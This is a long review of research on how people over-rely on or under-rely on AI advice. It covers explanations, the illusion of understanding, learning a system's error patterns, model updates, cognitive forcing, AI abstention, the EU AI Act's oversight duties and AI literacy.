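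A companion study, *What do we even know about interpretability?*, gives an example of this variation. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people the same model in two forms. One was a list of rules, such as "yes if A and B, or if C and D". The other was a scoring sheet, on which each fact earns points and a high enough total means yes. The two forms always give the same answer, but people relied more on the scoring sheet and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the scoring sheet's whole numbers with decimals, which made it look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the rules.

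Decimals make a simple sum look harder without adding to people's knowledge of the model, and that alone apparently made them more wary. People may therefore rely on interpretable models partly because the models look simple.

Explanations do not seem to protect even trained professionals from bad AI advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians short case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians saw AI predictions, some from a reasonable model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose heart failure in patients with a high body mass index. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image marking the parts of the chest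 X-ray that had influenced the model. With a biased model, those parts could be plainly irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with an explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study supports the view that explanations don't help, but not conclusively. Its results are compatible with explanations changing accuracy by anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7, and a 7-point gain would be valuable in a hospital.

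### Explanations in words

When an AI explains its advice by marking part of an X-ray, the reader has to work out what the mark means. A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which are easier to follow and possibly harder to resist. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays with AI advice, which sometimes came with an explanation in words or pictures. The researchers accounted for whether the advice and the explanation were each correct, and found that explanations in words led to over-reliance.

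Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) provide more detail in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a study of advice from the language model GPT-5.1. They asked each of 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had judged each car three times: from the photographs, from written details such as mileage, and from both together. The researchers chose cars so that its overall verdict was right exactly 75% of the time.

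All participants saw the overall verdict. Some also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the details, and some saw a short explanation with each verdict they were shown. The table gives errors per 100 decisions, with 60 people in each group.

| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts | With explanation | With separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 24.2 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
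| Followed wrong advice | 14.1 | 15.9 | 15.0 | 16.1 |
| Total errors | 38.3 | 36.8 | 36.1 | 33.1 |

With the fullest screen, people followed 77.4% of the right advice, up from 67.8% with the barest, but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice, down from 43.8%. They became more willing to accept advice but hardly better at telling whether it was right. Their total errors still fell, because GPT-5.1 was right three times as often as it was wrong. By the formula for two-option tasks, the same change in behaviour would increase errors only if the advice were right less than about 47% of the time. Even the best group made more errors than the 25 per 100 that would have come from accepting all the advice.

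The fall in overrides is less certain than the rise in agreement. On the cars that GPT-5.1 got wrong, the four groups did not differ reliably. Pooling the groups gives somewhat clearer evidence that the separate verdicts reduced overrides of wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%. With explanations, overrides fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be chance. Explanations also led people to follow more of the right advice, so they improved overall accuracy by about 3 points.

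When the photographs and the details led to the same verdict, people who could see both verdicts followed correct advice more often (80.0% against 70.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0% against 37.5%) than people who could not. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing them made practically no difference. Mishra and colleagues had made GPT-5.1 equally accurate in both situations, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. People probably took agreement as confirmation by a second source, although both verdicts came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice.

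The experiment shows how seeing more of a system's reasoning affects people, but it can't show the effect of understanding the system better, because the researchers didn't test how well participants understood GPT-5.1. Participants also never learned which of their decisions were right. In ordinary use, a buyer who lost money on a car or two might stop finding agreement persuasive.

Explanations do not increase agreement with wrong advice in every study. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw explanations listing the most influential facts accepted more correct advice and were no less likely to override incorrect advice. They also cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations made no further difference on average.

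### The feeling of understanding

An explanation may also fail because it leaves people thinking they understand more than they do. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out, step by step, how each device worked. Most people couldn't get very far, and their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. People can see the parts of a zip and know what it does, and they mistake this for knowing how it works.

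AI explanations seem likely to encourage the illusion, since they show a few parts of a system in a form that makes sense at a glance. Chromik and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested for it in people without technical training who used explanations of a model's individual predictions. The participants' sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined what they had understood about the model as a whole, just as other people's had with zips.

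A fall of this kind shows that people had overrated their understanding. It does not by itself show that the explanations were responsible, because people might have been just as overconfident without them. Another experiment that Mishra and colleagues mention gives more direct evidence. It found that "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information, raised people's trust in a system, so the extra trust can't have come from better knowledge of how the system worked.

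Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, measured how well 119 machine learning practitioners understood a model and its data. Some had interpretability tools, which produce charts and summaries of how a model behaves. They spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without the tools and were 17% less accurate. Kaur and colleagues explain this by bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. An analyst who sees a neat chart may think she has reached that point before she has looked at the data.

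These practitioners understood the model less well than the others did. If they had gone on to make more mistakes with it, someone might have wrongly cited them as people who had learned how it worked and then did worse. A researcher might have missed their poor understanding by only asking them to rate it, or by assuming that people given an explanation had absorbed it. The railway signallers' ratings of their own understanding have the same weakness.

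### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and Jörke (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit, and that over-reliance is therefore not simply human nature. They also argue that most explanations in earlier studies offered too little benefit to justify the effort.

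They tested this with mazes, in which a simulated AI suggested the way out. Suppose, using invented figures, that a large maze takes three minutes to solve, the AI is wrong one time in five, and taking the wrong exit loses the person ten minutes.

| What the person does | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Solves the maze without the AI | 3 minutes |
| Accepts the AI's exit | 2 minutes |
| Checks the AI's route in 20 seconds, and solves the maze if the route is wrong | 56 seconds |

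Without an explanation, the sensible choice is to accept the AI's suggested exit, even though it is wrong one time in five. If the AI draws its route, a person can see in 20 seconds whether it runs through a wall, so checking becomes the best choice and over-reliance should disappear. An explanation that took two minutes to read would make no difference. A quick explanation would also make no difference in a maze that people could solve in ten seconds, because they would not need it.

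The experiments supported this. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how much people over-relied. In some conditions explanations reduced over-reliance, so they do not always make people less critical.

The account also helps explain several disappointing results. Participants who saw the apartment formula could check the model's arithmetic, but that would not show whether three bathrooms were worth a million dollars. Clinicians who saw which part of an X-ray had influenced the AI still had to read the X-ray. The used-car explanations described how GPT-5.1 had reached its verdict but gave buyers no new evidence about the car. Fok and Weld (2024), whose work Mishra and colleagues draw on, similarly argue that explanations are useful when they let people verify the answer.

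Some results are harder to reconcile with the cost-benefit account. Tatasciore's students could find an aid's mistake by comparing a graph with a map, but they still caught no more wrong advice than before. A defender of the account can reply that the comparison took too much of their 25 seconds. But almost any failure can be explained afterwards by saying that checking took too much time or effort, so the account is informative only if researchers measure these separately. Vasconcelos and Jörke took a step towards this in their last study, which adapted a psychological method for valuing mental effort to measure how useful different explanations were to people.

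People in laboratory studies may also have less reason to check advice than they would at work. The people pricing apartments were paid the same whether their estimates were good or bad. Zhang, Tong and colleagues suggest in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that the long series of decisions typical of these experiments may also make people complacent. Flat pay and long tasks could make over-reliance look more common than it would be among people whose mistakes have consequences for them. But they cannot explain why people who saw a formula corrected fewer mistakes than people who did not, because both groups had the same pay and the same number of apartments.

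Checking a language model's explanation can also take little effort. Mishra and colleagues describe an experiment in which inconsistencies within a single explanation specifically reduced people's reliance on the AI's incorrect answers. A reader can notice that two sentences contradict each other without knowing the right answer or how the system works. The check fails when a language model argues consistently for a wrong answer, and the reader must then judge the case herself.

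## Learning where a system fails, and being made to check, 2012 to 2026

A reader who has to judge a language model's answer for herself would benefit from knowing which questions the model usually gets wrong. She can also change what some systems do next, and for those it helps to know how they work internally.

### Steering a music recommender

A music recommender chooses songs and adjusts to the listener's feedback. If she keeps hearing songs she dislikes, she has to work out what feedback would change the selection. In *Tell me more?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) taught people how a recommender chose songs and studied how well they could then personalise it.

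Participants quickly built sound mental models of the recommender's reasoning. *Tell me more?* also reports that the people whose models improved most were significantly more likely to make the recommender work to their satisfaction. People could act on what they knew, as they could with the wiring of the starship panel. For instance, someone who knows that a recommender compares songs by tempo can ask for slower music instead of rejecting fast songs one at a time.

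However, the link between improvement and satisfaction is a correlation. Listeners who enjoyed experimenting with the recommender might have learned more about it and ended up with better playlists, even if the knowledge itself contributed little. The result is better evidence that ordinary users can learn how a system works than that this learning improved their music.

Steering a system is also easier than catching its errors because the user gets clearer feedback. A listener knows within seconds that a song is wrong for her, but a doctor may not be able to tell from the diagnosis alone that it is wrong. It would help the doctor to know in advance which patients the system tends to misdiagnose.

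### Learning when Marvin is wrong

For *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues built an online game to study how people learn a system's error boundary. Players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. For each object, a player could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that always gave the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while the button earned nothing.

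The researchers set the right answers at random, so nobody could learn to spot defects. But Marvin's mistakes followed a rule. For example, it might be wrong about every small circle and right about everything else.

If Marvin is right about 80 objects in 100, a player who accepts every answer gains $3.20 from the right answers and loses $3.20 on the wrong ones, ending with nothing. A player who always presses the button also ends with nothing. A player who knows the rule for when Marvin is wrong presses the button only for those 20 objects and keeps the $3.20.

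On average, players came closer to this ideal as they went on, though not steadily. One player, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to reject its answers about small red circles. She then lost money on small blue ones, learned to reject those too, and made a mistake on another small red one before she worked out that colour was irrelevant. She made most of the mistakes that led her to the rule in the first 45 rounds.

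Some rules were easier to learn than others. Players scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. When Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule, but always right about the rest, the share of players making the correct choice still rose over time. When it was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, the share stayed close to half.

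A player facing the inconsistent Marvin can't tell whether a mistake belongs to the pattern or is an exception. She also has less to gain from finding the pattern. A mistake costs four times what a correct answer earns, so accepting an answer is worthwhile only if Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right. Outside the rule, the inconsistent Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting its answer earned 1 cent on average instead of 4.

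These results probably make people look like better learners than they are. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game, then dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. That would also have removed people who tried hard and never found the rule. The researchers also didn't test players' knowledge separately from their choices. The game can show which error boundaries people find easier to learn, but not whether knowing a boundary helps, because the game's design guaranteed that it would.

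### When the system changes

A user who has learned where a system fails can still trust it wrongly after an update. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. It is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, for whom she still trusts its predictions.

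They measure how far an update preserves what users could rely on:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

An update that introduces no new errors scores 1, because every answer that was right before is still right.

In an invented example, an update raises an AI's accuracy on 100 cases from 80% to 85%. One user has learned exactly which 20 cases the old version got wrong. She handles those herself, correctly, and accepts the AI's answers on the other 80. A second user accepts every answer. A third doesn't know where the AI fails, but checks a random half of its answers and corrects any mistakes she finds.

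| | Compatibility | Errors: knew the old limits | Errors: accepted everything | Errors: checked half at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | – | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Update with no new errors | 1.00 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Update with 10 new errors | 0.88 | 10 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Update with 15 new errors | 0.81 | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |

After the least compatible update, the user who knew the old version perfectly makes twice as many errors as the user who checks at random. She is also still doing 20 cases by hand that the AI now gets right, so under the payments in Marvin's game she would earn only 20 cents, compared with $1.00 for the user who accepts everything.

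A researcher who tested these users' knowledge shortly before the update and counted their errors shortly afterwards would have found that better understanding went with more errors. But the extra errors came from outdated knowledge. A user who knew the limits of the new version would still make no errors.

Bansal's group tested this by updating Marvin halfway through a game of 150 objects, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players scored higher after an update that only removed errors, for instance if Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares and was now wrong only about small blue squares. When the update introduced new errors, players scored lower than those whose Marvin had not improved. The damage was temporary, as the affected players' scores levelled out again once they had learned the new rule.

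Players could recover because they saw the result after every decision. The doctor may not learn for weeks whether a patient returned to hospital, and if she always follows the AI's advice on elderly patients, she may have no reason to compare its predictions with what happened.

The researchers tested how compatible ordinary updates are by training models to predict whether convicts would reoffend, patients would die in hospital and borrowers would fail to repay. They trained each model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. The replacements performed better, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Models trained on 200 examples are unstable, so updates to a mature product would probably score higher.

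But a high score isn't necessarily reassuring. Bansal and colleagues write that the score is 0 if all the errors are new, but by their formula it is 0 only if the new version fails on everything the old one got right. The doctor's old system was right about 95 patients in 100. If the new one is wrong only about two of those 95, it scores 93 ÷ 95, or about 0.98, even though both errors are new to her.

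Developers can make updates more compatible by changing how they train the replacement. Training normally penalises a model for its mistakes. Bansal's group added an extra penalty for mistakes on examples that the old model had got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty on examples the old model got right

The number λ is the weight the developer gives to avoiding new errors. In the researchers' tests, a moderate value improved compatibility with little loss of performance, but raising compatibility further reduced performance more.

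People can also make this kind of mistake when nobody has updated the system. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had 18 clinicians label medical terms in patients' notes for about eight hours each. The software offered ten labels for each term, and the clinicians could search for others among more than 400,000. They generally knew when the right label was likely to be missing and searched for it. But when the researchers removed the right label from a list where the clinicians would have expected it, the clinicians settled for a poorer one.

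A clinician who didn't know when to trust the list might have searched every time and found the right label. She would also have worked much more slowly, and over eight hours she might have stopped searching. Knowing the software's strengths was probably useful overall, even though it led to errors on the exceptions.

### People who never learned the pattern

Players had little to do except work out when Marvin was wrong. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 58 people with a harder job. They were volunteers from Stall Catchers, an online project in which the public helps Alzheimer's research by watching clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and judging whether the blood is flowing or has stalled.

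A simulated AI gave the volunteers advice that was correct for 75% of the clips. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions, which differed only in the kind of mistake they made. Volunteers saw 40 clips with the AI's advice and the correct answer afterwards, and another 40 with the advice alone. The researchers then asked which kind of vessel the AI got wrong more often. The table leaves out volunteers who did not answer.

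| AI's errors in every 40 clips | Said "stalled" | Said "equal" | Said "flowing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on stalled, 5 on flowing | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 9 on stalled, 1 on flowing | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| 1 on stalled, 9 on flowing | 1 | 10 | 5 |

In the two lopsided versions, nine of the AI's ten errors were of one kind, but only 9 of 33 volunteers named it correctly. Guessing among the three answers would have produced about 11 correct answers. Most volunteers were at least aware that they didn't know, since 72% disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of errors the AI was making.

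The volunteers had seen the correct answer for only ten of the AI's mistakes, and to notice the pattern they had to keep a mental tally while studying blurry clips. The pattern would have been useful, though, because the version that raised false alarms was right about 11 of the 12 clips it called flowing but only 19 of the 28 it called stalled. A volunteer who knew this could have looked most closely at the clips it called stalled.

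Volunteers' accuracy still rose from 66% without the AI to 73% with it, slightly below what they would have achieved by accepting all its advice. They followed about a third of the wrong advice from the version that raised false alarms and about half of that from the version that missed stalls. The likely reason is that they could often see that a false alarm was wrong, since working alone they correctly identified 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones.

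Knowing the AI's weaknesses was therefore only one way to catch its mistakes. An AI whose mistakes are obvious to users can be safer than an equally accurate one whose mistakes they can't see, even if the users never notice the difference. But the evidence that this improved final accuracy is weak. Volunteers with the false-alarm version were right 77% of the time, compared with 72% for the other two groups, and that difference could be due to chance.

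### Failing at easy tasks

The error boundaries of language models and other generative AI systems are especially hard to guess. These systems can summarise a long document and then miscount the letters in a short word. Researchers call this uneven ability a jagged frontier. A person who judges an AI as she would a colleague will expect it to do easy tasks well if it can do hard ones, and will sometimes be wrong.

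*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to such errors. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, and won 50 cents whenever they used it successfully.

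People bid less the more failures they had seen, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ reliably between failures on easy diagrams (23 cents) and failures on hard ones (25 cents), although the researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to lower bids more.

If the tool had kept the same success rate, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents after one failure in ten attempts, 35 cents after three and 25 cents after five. Between one failure and five, this value fell by 20 cents but people's bids fell by 6, so they seem to have under-relied most on the best tool. They had reasons to be cautious, however, because ten attempts are not much evidence and they now had to write the instructions to the tool themselves.

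Average bids can't show whether people learned the pattern. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the two changes could cancel out in her average. Anthis and colleagues suggest that future studies vary how easy an error pattern is to learn. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) also notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors.

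### Making people stop and think

If people often fail to learn where a system errs, designers can try to make them check its advice regardless. One way is a cognitive forcing function, a feature that prompts people to think for themselves before accepting advice. The program might ask for the user's own answer before showing the AI's, delay the advice, or show it only on request.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared these three designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people and found that forcing people to think significantly reduced over-reliance. This fits the apartment-pricing experiments, where making an estimate first seemed to remove the harm of seeing the formula, and neither result required people to understand the AI better.

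People trusted and liked the system less when it made them work harder. A company that chose among designs by user ratings might therefore pick the one that did least to prevent over-reliance. People with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited more than others.

The effect on total errors also depends on how much correct advice people reject as a result. Suppose an AI is correct 75% of the time on a two-option task, and forcing people to think cuts the share of wrong advice they follow by 15 percentage points. Total errors then fall only if the share of correct advice they follow drops by less than 5 points.

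Another approach is to give people something to check. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, describe an experiment by Kim and others in which explanations made people trust an AI's suggestions more, whether the suggestions were correct or not. Links to sources encouraged people to rely on correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones. The links help only if the sources are real and the reader opens them.

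Welzel and Vincent's own study was about writing, where there is often no single right answer. They asked 47 people to write about a short story, with and without AI suggestions, and measured how closely each text resembled a suggestion in wording, structure and tone. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts that resembled it more closely. The researchers then built an editor that showed writers, as they worked, how much of the AI's text they were reusing.

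Only four students tried the editor, thinking aloud as they wrote. They seemed to become more aware of what they had taken from the AI. It is unknown whether the editor reduces errors, because four people are too few to tell and the suggestions in the main study contained no deliberate mistakes. The researchers also did not establish how much time the constant feedback takes or how much it annoys writers.

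Similarity is also an imperfect guide to errors. The editor would warn a writer about reusing a suggested sentence even if she had corrected its errors. If she rewrites a false claim in her own words, the similarity score falls even though the claim is still false. The editor might still help if the warning made her reread what she had copied.

### When the AI declines to answer

Developers can also have the AI withhold advice that is likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and its user follows half of the wrong advice, making 10 errors. If the AI declines to answer in 20 cases, including 15 it would have got wrong, 5 pieces of wrong advice remain. Even if the user now trusts the AI more and follows 90% of that wrong advice, she makes an average of 4.5 errors by following it. But she has to decide the 20 declined cases alone, and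 they may be the hardest.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. For some participants the AI always gave advice, while for others it abstained on some decisions, after telling them it would advise selectively. When the AI sometimes abstained, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice they received, while those who didn't tended to accept less.

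The researchers argue that confident people tire of weighing advice against their own opinions, so they are more willing to listen when they get less of it. Less confident people want the help, and when an AI withholds it, they face a difficult decision without knowing why the AI gave no advice. A bank that had its AI abstain to protect its least knowledgeable customers might therefore find that they ignored more of its good advice.

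All the advice in this experiment was appropriate, so accepting more of it could only help. An exploratory analysis suggested that abstention made the self-described experts more accurate. But the experiment measured only under-reliance, not how well people catch the wrong advice that a selective AI still gives. The AI also abstained at random, to separate people's reaction to the abstentions from any improvement in its advice. If a real system abstained when it was unsure, users might assume that any advice it did give was safe to accept.

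### What European law expects of overseers

European legislators have made understanding a system's limits a legal requirement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to

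- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations properly, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, including hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

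The evidence supports the article's emphasis on capacities and limitations. Marvin's players benefited from knowing when it was wrong, even though they knew nothing about how it worked. The article doesn't require overseers to learn the mechanism for its own sake, which is sensible because theory did little to help the operators of simulated plants.

Whether overseers will acquire this understanding is much less clear. Most of the Stall Catchers volunteers with a lopsided AI failed to notice the pattern, even with feedback. An overseer who rarely finds out whether a decision was right has even less to learn from. Written information from the provider could make up for this, but some drivers in Victor's study crashed despite clear instructions about their car's limits.

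Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. Teaching Skitka's students about the bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. With some exceptions, it requires two people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's students made as many errors working together in pairs as they did alone. Two people who check separately, by contrast, can't simply defer to each other, although both may still defer to the machine.

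Article 14 does not specify how to establish that an overseer understands a system's limits. An employer could show her past cases and ask her to predict which ones the system got wrong. Seeing the failures would also be useful training, as it was for Manzey's engineering students. The employer would need to repeat the test after each significant update, because an overseer who had passed it on the old version might be the most likely to trust the new one where it fails.

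## AI literacy, expertise and overconfidence, 2022 to 2026

An employer could look for overseers who already know a lot about AI, or about the work it will help with, instead of teaching people about one system's failures. Those who know about AI and those who know the work are often different people. A loan officer, for example, may know a lot about lending but nothing about machine learning.

Domain expertise and AI literacy should also affect errors differently. Knowing more about lending raises h, the term in the error formula for the chance of getting a decision right without the AI. Knowing more about AI does not change h. It can only change which advice a person follows or, with a chatbot, how good the advice is, since a skilled user may ask better questions.

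AI literacy is general knowledge of how AI works and what it can do, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire.

### Law school problems with ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge their own work when they use AI. In the first of two studies, 246 people in the United States solved 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT was open beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering.

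Participants in the study by Fernandes and colleagues used ChatGPT and got 13.0 problems right on average. In an earlier study, 3,543 people averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so participants would have done slightly better by copying its answers. Afterwards, they guessed that they had got 16.5 right on average. The gain from using AI and the overestimate were therefore both about 3.5 problems, but Fernandes and colleagues round the gain to three and the overestimate to four.

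Participants then filled in a 31-item questionnaire about their own AI literacy. Its three parts cover technical understanding of AI, critical appraisal of it, and practical application.

The second study had 452 people, 245 using ChatGPT and 207 working without it. This time the researchers offered a bonus for estimates close to the real score, but it made little difference. People with ChatGPT got 13.3 right on average and thought they had got 17.1.

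The table shows how each part of the questionnaire correlated with people's results in the two studies, with the first study's figure first. An asterisk marks correlations that differ reliably from zero.

| | Technical understanding | Critical appraisal | Practical application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in answers | 0.13*, 0.21* | 0.25*, 0.14* | 0.24*, 0.22* |
| Estimate of own score | 0.17*, 0.18* | 0.14*, 0.21* | 0.10, 0.19* |
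| Overestimate of own score | 0.21*, 0.20* | 0.10, 0.14* | 0.05, 0.09 |
| Problems right | −0.06, −0.04 | 0.06, 0.08 | 0.06, 0.12 |

All three parts were associated with higher confidence. Only technical understanding was associated with a larger overestimate in both studies. The link was weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation between people. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the overestimate was less than one problem (out of 20) larger for someone one standard deviation above the mean in technical understanding than for someone at the mean.

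The last row is the most relevant to errors. People who rated their technical understanding highly got about as many problems right as everyone else but thought they had done better. The studies therefore found that self-rated AI literacy went with misjudged performance, not with more mistakes.

The last row is also fairly good evidence that this kind of literacy did not help much. With 246 people, a correlation of −0.06 is compatible with a true value between about −0.19 and 0.07, so any benefit was probably small.

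Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. These ratings come closer to measuring error detection, because people who are no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones won't know which to check again. On average, participants were more confident in a random one of their right answers than in a random one of their wrong answers about 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In the second study, people who rated their technical understanding highly were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (a correlation of −0.21). In the first study, the correlation was only −0.10 and could have been chance.

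### Literate or just confident

Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people rated their own AI literacy, and that those who know little may overestimate what they know. This is a serious problem for a study of overconfidence, because people who tend to think well of themselves will probably claim both to understand AI and to have solved 17 problems, and the two claims will correlate even if those people know nothing about AI. Research on the illusion of explanatory depth found that people overrate their understanding of zips, and neural networks are harder to see inside. The questionnaire also came after the problems, so people who believed they had done well with ChatGPT may have rated their AI literacy more generously.

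A quiz about AI would have helped to separate knowledge from self-regard. Giving the literacy questionnaire to the group who worked without ChatGPT would also have helped, but the researchers did not do this. If people who claimed technical understanding had been just as overconfident without AI, the correlation between claimed understanding and overconfidence would have had little to do with AI. The group without ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.9 problems, almost exactly as much as people with ChatGPT, which makes it doubtful that using AI caused the overestimate.

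Everyone in this study consulted ChatGPT on the same 20 problems, so differences in use during the task are less of a concern than in the sugar factory study, where poor controllers saw more of the system. Differences in earlier AI use could still have affected the results, because heavy users may have felt more literate and also grown used to accepting ChatGPT's answers.

The studies also bear on people who are weak at the task itself. In the Dunning–Kruger effect, named after two psychologists, people with little skill overestimate themselves most, while skilled people are more accurate or even too modest. Fernandes and colleagues looked for the effect with a model in which the share of problems a person believes she got right depends on

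(skill + bias) ÷ noise

A positive bias means that people generally overestimate themselves. Noise above 1 pulls everyone's estimate towards the middle of the scale, so weak solvers overestimate themselves the most. The noise was 1.78 in the earlier sample without AI and 1.01 in the first study with ChatGPT. In the second study, it was 1.53 without ChatGPT and 1.13 with it. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappears when people use AI.

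ChatGPT may have brought people's scores so close together that differences in skill mattered little. Even so, the lowest-scoring group in the first study overestimated their score by 4.5 problems, compared with 1.7 for the highest-scoring group. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that AI may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how well they had done.

### A little knowledge of AI

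In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, beginners to trust it too much because they think they understand it, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. The correlations in the table, by contrast, are calculated as if each extra bit of literacy had the same effect.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants identified aircraft in a hypothetical military scenario, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into a single measure called "background".

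People with the least background were slightly too likely to reject the algorithm's advice. People with only a little background relied on the algorithm too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people with the most background.

A curve of this shape could explain why smaller studies disagree, even if their measurements are all correct. A researcher who compares complete novices with beginners will find that people who know more about AI over-rely on it more. One who compares beginners with specialists may find the opposite, and one who recruits all three groups may find no correlation.

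The survey is large and covers countries that most experiments leave out. But Horowitz and Kahn did not teach anyone about AI, so the people who had learned a little may have done so because they liked technology, and would have trusted the algorithm anyway. The measure of background mixes understanding with use. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day without knowing how it works could score about the same as someone who has read about machine learning but avoids using AI.

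Experience can change how much people rely on a system without improving their understanding of it. The 2024 policy brief by Kahn and colleagues describes a study in which drivers who started with a more capable automated system carried their trust over to other, potentially worse systems. Such drivers have more experience than beginners, but some of it is with a different system.

### Cadets and the public

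Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, whose education covers AI and military decision-making. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the nine-country survey who were similar in age and education.

In the experiment, the cadets showed less automation bias than the public and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. The opposite result was also plausible, since officers who prepare for very fast battles might hand too much over to machines to gain speed. But cadets also know that they may one day use such systems when lives depend on it, which is a reason for care. The finding is encouraging for those who want to teach AI literacy, because the cadets had taken courses, not just rated themselves as knowledgeable.

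However, nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The academy selects its students, and cadets differ from other young people in discipline, motivation and much of their training. The survey of the public also took place roughly two years or more before the cadets' survey in May 2025, and many people the cadets' age started using chatbots in between. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove the training was responsible.

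### Knowing about AI and using it a lot

Unlike Horowitz and Kahn, Ren (2026) measured literacy and use separately in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*. In the study, 342 students at a Chinese university worked through 24 reasoning tasks. One group had no AI, another could consult ChatGPT, and a third could do so but had to answer three questions before deciding, such as what would make them reject its recommendation.

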